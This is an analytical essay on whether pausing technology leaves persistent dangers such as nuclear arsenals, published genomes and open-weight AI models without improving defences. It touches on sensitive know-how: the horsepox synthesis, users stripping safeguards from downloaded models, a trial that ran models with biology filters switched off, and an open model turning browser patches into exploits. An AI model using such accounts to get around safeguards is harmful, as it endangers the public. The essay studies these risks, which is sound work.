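# Dangerous capabilities that cannot be recalled, and whether a technological pause can spare defence

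## What is the worry about pausing while dangerous capabilities persist?

A technological pause is a deliberate halt or slowing of research and development. Its supporters usually want time to find out whether a technology is safe, or to settle who may use it and how. A pause can cover a single line of work, as when a government stops funding one kind of virus experiment. In principle, it can also be a *general slowdown*, which applies to all advanced technology, including the research behind vaccines, detectors and other protections. *Selective restraint* holds back some lines of work and lets others, chiefly defensive ones, continue.

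The worry is that if a pause also stops protections from improving, a society that paused out of caution could face known dangers throughout with only the defences it had at the start. Nine states already have nuclear weapons. Biologists have published a good deal about how pathogens spread and kill. Some AI companies have released the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download and run a copy. Stopping research does not obviously undo any of this.

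### The long reflection

The most ambitious reason for waiting comes from moral philosophy. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gathers the early statements of it, most of them by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill points out that Aristotle was clever and cared a great deal about ethics, yet still thought slavery was justified because it let some people live well. Present-day values probably contain mistakes just as large, so it would be rash to rely on them to make an *irreversible choice*, one that nobody can later undo without unacceptable losses. MacAskill instead proposes a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity works out what is worth aiming for before it commits itself. In one interview he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years.

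Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, brought the idea to a wide audience in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the reflection could last for centuries. The choices Ord would put off include how to govern settlements on many planets, and whether to alter human bodies, either all in the same way or in many different ways. They also include whether people want one unified future or a diversity of them, and whether diverse ones would need a constitution to keep them from war. MacAskill would also put off handing moral judgement to machines, and thinks it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell a set of obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

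Even if nothing goes wrong, humanity loses a little by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so 10,000 years of reflection would lose two parts in a million of what humanity could ever reach. The worry about pausing is therefore almost entirely that something might go wrong in the meantime.

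Both philosophers saw this, and both put safety first. In the strategy of *The Precipice*, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, humanity first gets itself out of danger and only then starts to reflect. MacAskill wants extinction risk reduced to roughly zero before the reflection begins, and expects technology to be far more powerful by then than it is today. So neither proposes stopping technology now to reflect. The worry applies to a different plan, which uses their reasons for deliberating to justify a pause while the risks are still high.

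Their own ordering has a weakness, though. The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also excerpts, doubts that anyone can count on reaching the reflection. He expects most bad futures to come from events that pass a point of no return before careful people are in control. Anyone who shares that doubt has a reason to want to slow down early.

### State risk, step risk and the offence-defence balance

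Whether pausing early helps depends on how a risk changes over time. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines smarter than people. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines a *state risk* as one that comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A bicycle left unlocked outside a station, for instance, is more likely to be stolen the longer it stays there. The wiki's example is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen.

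A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, such as crossing a busy road. Waiting at the kerb for ten minutes does not make the crossing ten times as dangerous. The wait may make it safer, if a gap opens in the traffic, or it may make no difference. According to the wiki entry, there is no general presumption for or against postponing a step, since it depends on what changes during the wait.

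One technology can carry both step and state risks. Building the first atomic bombs was a step risk, and living with nuclear arsenals ever since has been a state risk. A long deliberation requires the state risks to be very small. *What is existential security*, a forum post on Ord's term for lasting safety, states that the yearly risk must either keep trending downwards or be extremely low and roughly stable. Even a low yearly risk, if it never falls, practically guarantees a catastrophe given enough time.

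The size of a state risk depends in turn on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how hard it is to cause harm with the available technology compared to preventing or limiting that harm. For example, spraying graffiti on a wall takes a minute and cleaning it off takes an afternoon, so the balance favours the vandal. A coating that paint doesn't stick to would shift the balance towards the wall's owner, but only after someone had invented it.

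### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People are good at drawing balls out but have no way of putting them back, because, in Bostrom's words, "we cannot un-invent."

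Bostrom illustrates a black ball by supposing that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes humanity's escape to luck. In his imagined history, secrecy fails because others rediscover the method, and banning the materials fails because they are everywhere. The knowledge survives even if civilization collapses, and it becomes usable again as soon as somebody relearns how to make sheet glass.

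The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is the claim that the urn holds at least one such ball. More exactly, the claim is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act, the world has no dependable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis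 is true, but says nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

Bostrom notes in passing that vulnerabilities open and close, and this is the point that matters most for a pause. A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous method. It closes when protective technology makes the damage tolerable at a reasonable cost, or when people lose the ability to use the method. If no protection is possible and people keep the ability, the world stays vulnerable for good. A general slowdown that begins while a vulnerability is open blocks any protection that still has to be invented, and it does nothing to take away people's ability to use the method.

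How bad it is to pause while dangerous capabilities persist depends on which technologies remain undiscovered. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom, assumes that the full set of possible technologies would be safe and that only some orders of discovery are dangerous. For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or an engineered improvement to the immune system could each protect against bioterrorism. On that assumption, stopping halfway is close to the worst thing to do. Bostrom, however, allows for cases in which protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or in which destruction keeps the advantage even when technology is fully developed. In those cases, continuing to develop technology would not bring safety either.

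### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the worry becomes an argument that someone can check piece by piece:

1. Dangerous capabilities persist. The knowledge, weapons and AI models that people already have remain when research stops.
2. A general slowdown stalls defence, because the research that would produce better protections stops along with everything else.
3. The *hazard rate*, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet, therefore stays level or rises. It rises if existing capabilities become cheaper and spread to more people, a process known as *diffusion*.
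4. The pause lasts long enough for this to matter, since the chance of survival falls as the hazard adds up over the years.

Later sections test each premise. The third is less secure than the word "therefore" suggests, because a society that has stopped inventing can still stockpile masks, guard its laboratories better and dismantle warheads, all of which could lower the hazard without new technology. The fourth treats the length of the pause as fixed, but a government that saw the danger growing might end the pause. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a general slowdown carries a serious risk of its own. To conclude that a slowdown is worse than carrying on, we would also need to know how dangerous carrying on would be.

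The writers who have come closest to making this argument disagree about how far it goes. David Manheim published a short version, *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, in February 2024. He credits Lewis Anslow with the idea that people wrongly treat technological stagnation as safer than acceleration. Manheim says the mistake is to assume that freezing technology would also freeze society. He argues that existing AI systems would keep feeding disinformation and automating jobs as companies found new uses for them. His historical example is the movement against nuclear power. Demand for energy kept growing, so delaying nuclear power led to more coal use.

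That example supports the worry less than it seems to. Opponents of nuclear power held back one technology while the rest of the economy carried on, and the harm came from the dirtier substitute that filled the gap. This is little evidence about what would happen if defences stopped improving. A reader who had worked as a regulator in both industries objected, in the comments on the essay, that public hostility to nuclear power produced the strict rules that made it safe. Manheim replied that the essay does not compare safety in the two fields and claims only that the same fallacy appears in both. Manheim calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" and leaves open whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or shut everything down, so the essay does not claim that a pause is the worse option.

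MacAskill is more worried, and fears in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that falling birth rates will slow research until progress stalls, possibly at an unsustainable level of technology, where people can make terrible weapons but cannot yet protect themselves from them. A civilisation stuck for ever with the technology of the 1920s would also have been unsustainable, because it would have gone on burning fossil fuels until they ran out. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critical review of the book in the New Republic, describes stagnation as "a terrifying prospect" for MacAskill. MacAskill's argument is the closest in print to the full argument, but it differs in a way that matters for the fourth premise. The stagnation MacAskill describes befalls a society, which may have no means of getting out of it, whereas a society that chose a pause can in principle choose to end it.

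Bostrom introduced the terms "state risk" and "step risk" but reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on chapter 14 of his book, he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. Faster progress in computer hardware therefore looked bad from an impersonal standpoint, which gives future people their full weight. It looked better from the standpoint of people now alive, most of whom will die within a century unless technology saves them.

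The same notes record an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thought Bostrom had set the state risks too low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and see no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step on the way from a star to a spacefaring civilisation must therefore be extraordinarily hard to pass. This step is known as the Great Filter. If it still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that killed its makers and spread through space would be as visible as they would have been. Other dangers, especially early ones, would then deserve more of the worry. This argument infers a lot from one observation, and two readers challenged it. One replied that the known risks, even taken together, look nowhere near deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the hard step is behind us. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy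 its makers without spreading through space.

### Why the next step may be worse

*An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, addressed partly to the effective altruism movement (EA), states the idea that people who want a pause generally start from: if everyone stopped building superintelligence tomorrow, nobody would need to fear what a superintelligence might do. Bostrom's urn metaphor supports them as much as it supports their critics. His hypothesis assumes that technological development continues, so a society that stopped developing new technologies would not draw a black ball from the urn.

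Delay can also give people time to learn more about the step itself. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The scientists would presumably have thought it greatly desirable for humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

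The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued for moving quickly even through a dangerous period, because going faster raises the risk for a while but shortens the exposure, making the total risk lower. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* replied, with advanced AI in mind, that this argument probably fails if the peak risk is high enough.

*State vs. step risk* goes further and infers that most existential risk lies in transitions, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. The inference is loose, since nuclear arsenals are human-made and threaten people every year that they exist. Ord's estimates are more useful. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports them as one in six for all existential risk over the next hundred years and one in ten for AI alone. A pause that removed all the AI risk and changed nothing else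 would leave a risk of about one in fifteen. That is a great improvement for one century, but if the remaining risk stayed constant for ten centuries, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe would be about even. This calculation is rough and probably too pessimistic for a general slowdown, because part of the remaining risk comes from biotechnology that nobody has invented yet, which such a slowdown would also delay.

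Few people are asking for a general slowdown. Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention is hardly realistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe if it lasted, but he sees good sense in giving up especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. Most proposals for an AI pause likewise target only *frontier models*, the most capable systems yet built, so work on vaccines could continue. The second premise would then hold only for defences that themselves depend on more capable AI.

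## Can weapons knowledge and nuclear arsenals be undone?

A dangerous capability depends on several ingredients, and a country may have some but lack others. Making a working weapon requires written knowledge, such as a design or a gene sequence. It also requires *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people gain by practising and working beside experts, and which documents do not fully convey. The other ingredients are materials, such as plutonium or a live virus, and an organisation that can fund and sustain the work for years. The argument's first premise was that dangerous capabilities persist when research stops. Its truth depends on whether people can destroy each of these ingredients, keep it from others or let it lapse.

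Bostrom's remark that "we cannot un-invent" fits written knowledge best. A government can keep a document secret for a while, but once copies have spread, nobody can be sure of having collected them all. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, a month before the first explosion.

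### The case for "uninvention"

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, nevertheless argued in 1995 that people could partly "uninvent" the bomb. They published the full argument in the *American Journal of Sociology*, and MacKenzie included a later version in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that nuclear physics textbooks will survive anything short of social collapse, but the skill of designing and building weapons is held by particular people. If those people die without training successors, anyone who later wants a bomb will have to repeat something like the original invention.

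Part of their evidence is that the first bomb-makers badly misjudged how hard the job would be. Edward Teller recalled that a fellow physicist, Eugene Wigner, had advised him not to join Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, because the work there would be too easy. Wigner thought the hard part was producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

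The attempts to copy the bomb are more persuasive evidence. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description, some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full backing, but its copy still took four years, slightly longer than the American original. Britain had an even better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people besides its industrial workers, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. The British bomb took five years and differed from the American one it was meant to copy. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it.

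Iraq began work on a nuclear weapon in the mid-1970s and still had none by the Gulf War of 1991, although it had ample money and computing power and could buy much of its equipment from Western companies. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 caused part of the delay, but MacKenzie also reports that a shortage of skilled people held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who were emphatic that computer programs of up to a million lines had not replaced human judgement. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers even at the height of the Cold War, and it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

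### Objections to it

MacKenzie and Spinardi raise most of the objections themselves. The length of each programme is a poor measure of how hard the skills are to learn, because nearly every country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium at the same time, and some were in more of a hurry than others. The designers they interviewed may have stressed judgement because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, although the minority who favoured a ban said much the same. Countries also tended to move quickly from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of the four that followed the United States did so faster than it had.

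Every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked. If the skills were local and hard to pass on, some of those tests should have failed. The clearest failures were in the United States, where a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two bombs fizzled in 1953. But Livermore had chosen to try new designs, so its failures are weaker evidence of how hard it is to repeat an old one.

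A second invention would also be easier than the first, because everybody now knows that the bomb works. French officials doubted that any country but a superpower could build one until Britain tested its own in 1952. The nuclear power industry trains people to handle the same materials. Manufacturers also build skills into machines over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" and is now done with standard equipment that laboratories buy. Every well-documented programme has aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a group with stolen material could avoid much of the work if it wanted only one crude device.

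The evidence therefore doesn't support a word as strong as "uninvention". MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. After a long gap, rebuilding an arsenal would take considerable effort even with complete records, and foreign intelligence agencies might notice it in time. Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal in 2013, likewise calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The usefulness of the delay depends on which intelligence agencies are watching. American intelligence followed even South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail.

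### Two cases of stopping

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it has tried hard to remain able to do so. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how President Clinton ordered the weapons laboratories in 1993 to be ready to test within two to three years of a decision. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises, and maintained a list of retired experts they could call back. Even so, researchers at Johns Hopkins University concluded in 2021 that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, said testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed."

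In this case, a rich country lost much of a skill within thirty years while paying to keep it. But the finding applies mainly to tests with full scientific instruments. In 2017 the Department of Energy thought a simple test would take only six to ten months if officials waived some of the usual procedures.

Skill in maintaining the warheads has lasted better because the government has spent heavily on it. Ritchie argues that a weapons complex survives only if people keep recruiting, training, repairing and persuading politicians to pay. Weapons skills would therefore lapse during a general slowdown only if it reached the weapons laboratories. If governments stopped civilian research but kept servicing their arsenals, weapons designers would keep their skills while vaccine developers lost theirs.

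South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six complete bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed in 1990. Engineers took the weapons apart, melted down the enriched uranium and destroyed the design documents. In 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs and their dismantling in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that monitors nuclear material, checked the uranium against production records.

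South Africa thus got rid of the weapons, the paperwork and the organisation within about two years. It kept the uranium, under inspection, and its engineers kept their knowledge. It has shown no sign of rebuilding since. The reasons are largely political. The Cold War and the war on its northern border were ending, and the government expected to hand over power. Ritchie distinguishes a state's *capacity* to rearm from its *intent*. South Africa lost the intent before it gave up the weapons, and the intent has not returned. Ritchie thinks that any disarmed state could probably rearm if it made doing so a national priority, whatever it took.

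### The arsenals that remain

No large nuclear power has gone nearly as far, but arsenals have shrunk a great deal. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026. That is a fall of more than four-fifths, most of it in the 1990s. Russia now has about 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620. The other six nuclear states have 1,105 between them.

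The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling warheads they retired earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). New warheads may soon outnumber those the two countries dismantle each year. The number available for use, however, reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has risen every year since, to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on missiles at high alert.

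Dismantling a warhead also leaves behind its most important ingredient, the plutonium or enriched uranium. The United States still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, and the main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years. Enriched uranium is easier to deal with, because engineers can dilute it until it is useful only as reactor fuel. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons, and American power stations used it as fuel.

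For fifteen years the New START treaty capped the American and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest, at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each (those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers). It expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials said they would stay within the main limits as long as the United States did. By August the two governments were not discussing the issue. Kommersant (2026), in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, reported that Moscow had offered to prolong the limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

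In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a general agreement does not limit anyone's warheads.

Outsiders also know less about nuclear arsenals than they used to. The treaty required both countries to declare their deployed forces, and Kristensen and Korda no longer have those figures. Britain stopped publishing its operational numbers in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same. Arsenals can therefore grow during a pause on new technology, and their growth is becoming harder to measure.

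### Would a disarmed world stay disarmed?

In his 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, Thomas Schelling, an economist who won the Nobel prize for work on conflict and cooperation, considered what would happen if all nine nuclear states gave up their warheads. Each would know that its rivals could rebuild, so each would keep plans and people ready to produce a few bombs quickly, and would prepare to destroy its rivals' facilities before they produced any. In a crisis, the first country to rearm could dictate terms, so all would have a reason to start early. Schelling thought this would be a nervous world, and doubted that it would be safer than one in which a few states hold arsenals that no first strike could eliminate.

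The journalist Jonathan Schell had started from the same fact twenty-five years earlier and drawn a more hopeful conclusion. In *The Abolition* (1984), he argued that if every country can rebuild, a country that cheats gains only a short lead and must expect its victims to catch up and retaliate. He called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." He also proposed letting countries keep defences against nuclear attack, so that a cheat with a handful of bombs could not count on being able to use them.

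Schell and Schelling disagree mainly about the first few weeks of a race to rearm. Schell's scheme works if the victim's factories survive those weeks, so they must be well hidden, widely scattered or heavily defended. If a cheat could destroy them all with its first few bombs, Schelling is right. Neither writer could point to a real case.

Ritchie gives a reason to doubt a premise they both share. If the United States could not keep its test teams ready while it still had thousands of warheads and money to spend on them, a disarmed country would find it very hard to keep a whole weapons industry on standby for decades. Voters and officials would lose interest, and good engineers would choose other careers. Rebuilding would then take years, which would ease some of Schelling's fears because other countries could more easily detect it and respond. But countries would probably lose their expertise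 at different rates, and the one that kept the most would have an advantage.

Even Schelling's nervous world would have an advantage, since a false alarm could not start a nuclear war within the hour if nobody had a bomb to launch. Disarmament would therefore lower today's state risk without new technology, which supports the earlier doubt about whether the hazard rate must stay level or rise during a pause.

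### Genomes and the horsepox case

Governments can control the materials for nuclear weapons more easily than any other obstacle to building them. Enriching uranium takes large plants that satellites and inspectors can find. Biological weapons have no equivalent, since a virus replicates once it has cells to grow in.

Scientists publish the genomes of dangerous viruses because doctors need them to design diagnostic tests and vaccines and to track outbreaks. The main public databases in Europe, Japan and the United States exchange their contents daily, and researchers everywhere download copies. If a database deleted an entry, those copies would remain. Similarly, developers who have released an AI model's weights cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Nobody can withdraw the techniques for making DNA to order either, because much of modern medicine and biology depends on them.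 Governments can still restrict who buys synthetic DNA and ask scientists to hold back unpublished results.

Synthesis also weakens control over materials, because it can turn a written sequence back into a virus. A team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made the horsepox virus this way, and the work became public in 2017. Horsepox is related to smallpox but poses little danger to people, and scientists believed it was extinct in nature. The team bought the DNA from a commercial supplier, reportedly for about $100,000, and published its paper in January 2018. It was working with a company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

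The worry was about smallpox itself. Vaccination wiped out the disease by 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the virus. For decades governments argued about whether to destroy these stocks. After the horsepox work, destroying them would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone, because its genome has been public since the 1990s. Critics said the paper made a dangerous route easier to follow for the sake of a vaccine the world hardly needed. Evans replied that specialists already knew such a synthesis was possible and that governments needed to face it.

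Both sides are partly right. The genome and the general method were public before the team began, so keeping the horsepox work secret would not have removed the danger. But the paper removed doubt about whether the method works for a virus of this kind, much as the British bomb test had removed French doubts, and retracting the paper could not undo that.

It is harder to say how much skill the work took. The World Health Organization's smallpox advisers heard about the project in 2016 and reported that it had not required exceptional knowledge, money or time. But they had spent their careers on this family of viruses, and experts are poor judges of how hard their routine work is for others. That is why Wigner could tell Teller that designing the bomb would be too easy.

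### How much protection does laboratory skill give?

The best historical evidence that skill matters in biology comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a researcher at George Mason University who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet bioweapons programme, which continued in secret after the country joined the treaty banning such weapons, employed tens of thousands of people but produced far fewer weapons than its size would suggest. Secrecy kept scientists from learning from colleagues at other institutes, and moving production of a weapon between sites could take years even when the documents and some of the experts moved too.

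Iraq's biological programme had state money but produced only crude weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed thirteen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, was rich and had trained scientists, yet all its attempts at a biological weapon failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames such failures largely on management. Leaders who promote people for loyalty and forbid them to talk to each other make it very hard for anyone to build skill.

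These cases show that money and documents are not enough, but the barrier may not be permanent. A better-run group might have succeeded where the cult failed. All the cases also began before cheap DNA synthesis, and long before anyone could ask an AI model why an experiment had failed.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models can replace the missing teacher. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google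 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference far too small to be meaningful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if the hard part is seeing how the work is done.

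The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate somewhat, made no difference, or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

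Because so few participants finished, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is still fairly good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. In one respect it understates the barrier, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. But more than half of the beginners managed to grow cells with nothing but the internet, although this was supposed to be a delicate craft that people learn only from a mentor. The models tested are also well over a year old, and their replacements are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn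 against reading their result as a worst case.

Laboratory skill in biology would also survive a pause more easily than bomb-making skill. Only weapons laboratories train people to design warheads, so that skill fades if they close. Universities and drug companies train thousands of people in ordinary laboratory biology every year, and much of what they learn would be useful to a weapon-maker too. This skill would decay only if medicine and biology stopped almost completely, which nobody who wants better vaccines would accept.

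Knowledge on paper fits the first premise almost perfectly, then, while the other ingredients fit it to very different degrees.

| Part of the capability | Can people get rid of it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear designs, and the knowledge that a bomb works | No. Secrecy only delays the spread | Indefinitely |
| Skill in designing and testing nuclear weapons | Yes, if practice stops and experts retire without successors | American readiness to test declined badly within 30 years |
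| Nuclear warheads | Yes. The world total fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 in 2026 | Decades, with regular maintenance |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Partly. Engineers can dilute uranium, but most plutonium from dismantled American warheads is in storage | Thousands of years or more |
| A nuclear weapons organisation | Yes. South Africa closed its own in about two years | As long as a government pays for it |
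| Published genomes and DNA synthesis methods | No. Governments can only restrict access to some services and to unpublished results | Indefinitely |
| Stocks of a dangerous virus | Yes, but synthesis may allow somebody to make it again | Decades in a freezer |
| General laboratory skill in biology | No, as long as medicine needs it | No decay expected, and better tools may reduce the skill needed |

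## Can an AI model be withdrawn once its weights are public?

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and the weights store whatever the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, freely available software and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and offer *hosted models*, which run on the company's own computers and which customers use over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

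The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, fix flaws in its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, because it runs on somebody else's machine, and users can also remove the safeguards that came with it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes this comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

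A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but existing copies would have kept working.

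Weights are as easy to copy as a published genome, and unlike a warhead, a stored copy needs no upkeep. A model that can break into computers also supplies much of the skill needed to do so, which a document does not. This applies mainly to work done entirely on a computer, since in the trial with novices, the models of mid-2025 did not make up for inexperience at the laboratory bench.

### Does an old model stay dangerous?

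*You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) argues that dangerous abilities outlast any later progress in safety, because better safeguards on new models do nothing for the old ones. It predicts that by 2035 people will find it trivial to get around the safeguards on today's best models, and that some of those models' abilities, above all "anything biological," will be just as deadly as they are now.

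Put that way, the argument is too broad. Mcmurchie's main example is Claude Fable 5.2, a hosted model, which Anthropic could retire or put behind a better filter long before 2035. The argument needs a model whose weights are public, and Mcmurchie adds that an open equivalent arriving next year would serve just as well. Mcmurchie also says that some of the other examples, such as an attack that disables a country's air traffic control, are guesswork. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that the harm a published model can do falls only as fast as defences against it improve.

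In software, defences do improve. Once a company repairs a flaw, an old model can no longer exploit it on computers with the repair installed. The old model may find other flaws, but defenders with newer models can look for them first.

Fixes take time to reach users, though, and attackers can use the delay. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave security fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

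Nobody can fix every security bug, and *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) gives two reasons. Code never captures exactly what people want a program to do, so there is always room for error. Modern programs also work together across many organisations that do not show each other their code, so nobody can check the whole system. Patching will therefore protect some organisations from an old model sooner than others. The model will become harmless to a well-run bank long before it becomes harmless to a hospital with old equipment.

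An old model may also improve a little, because its users can train it further or connect it to better tools. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

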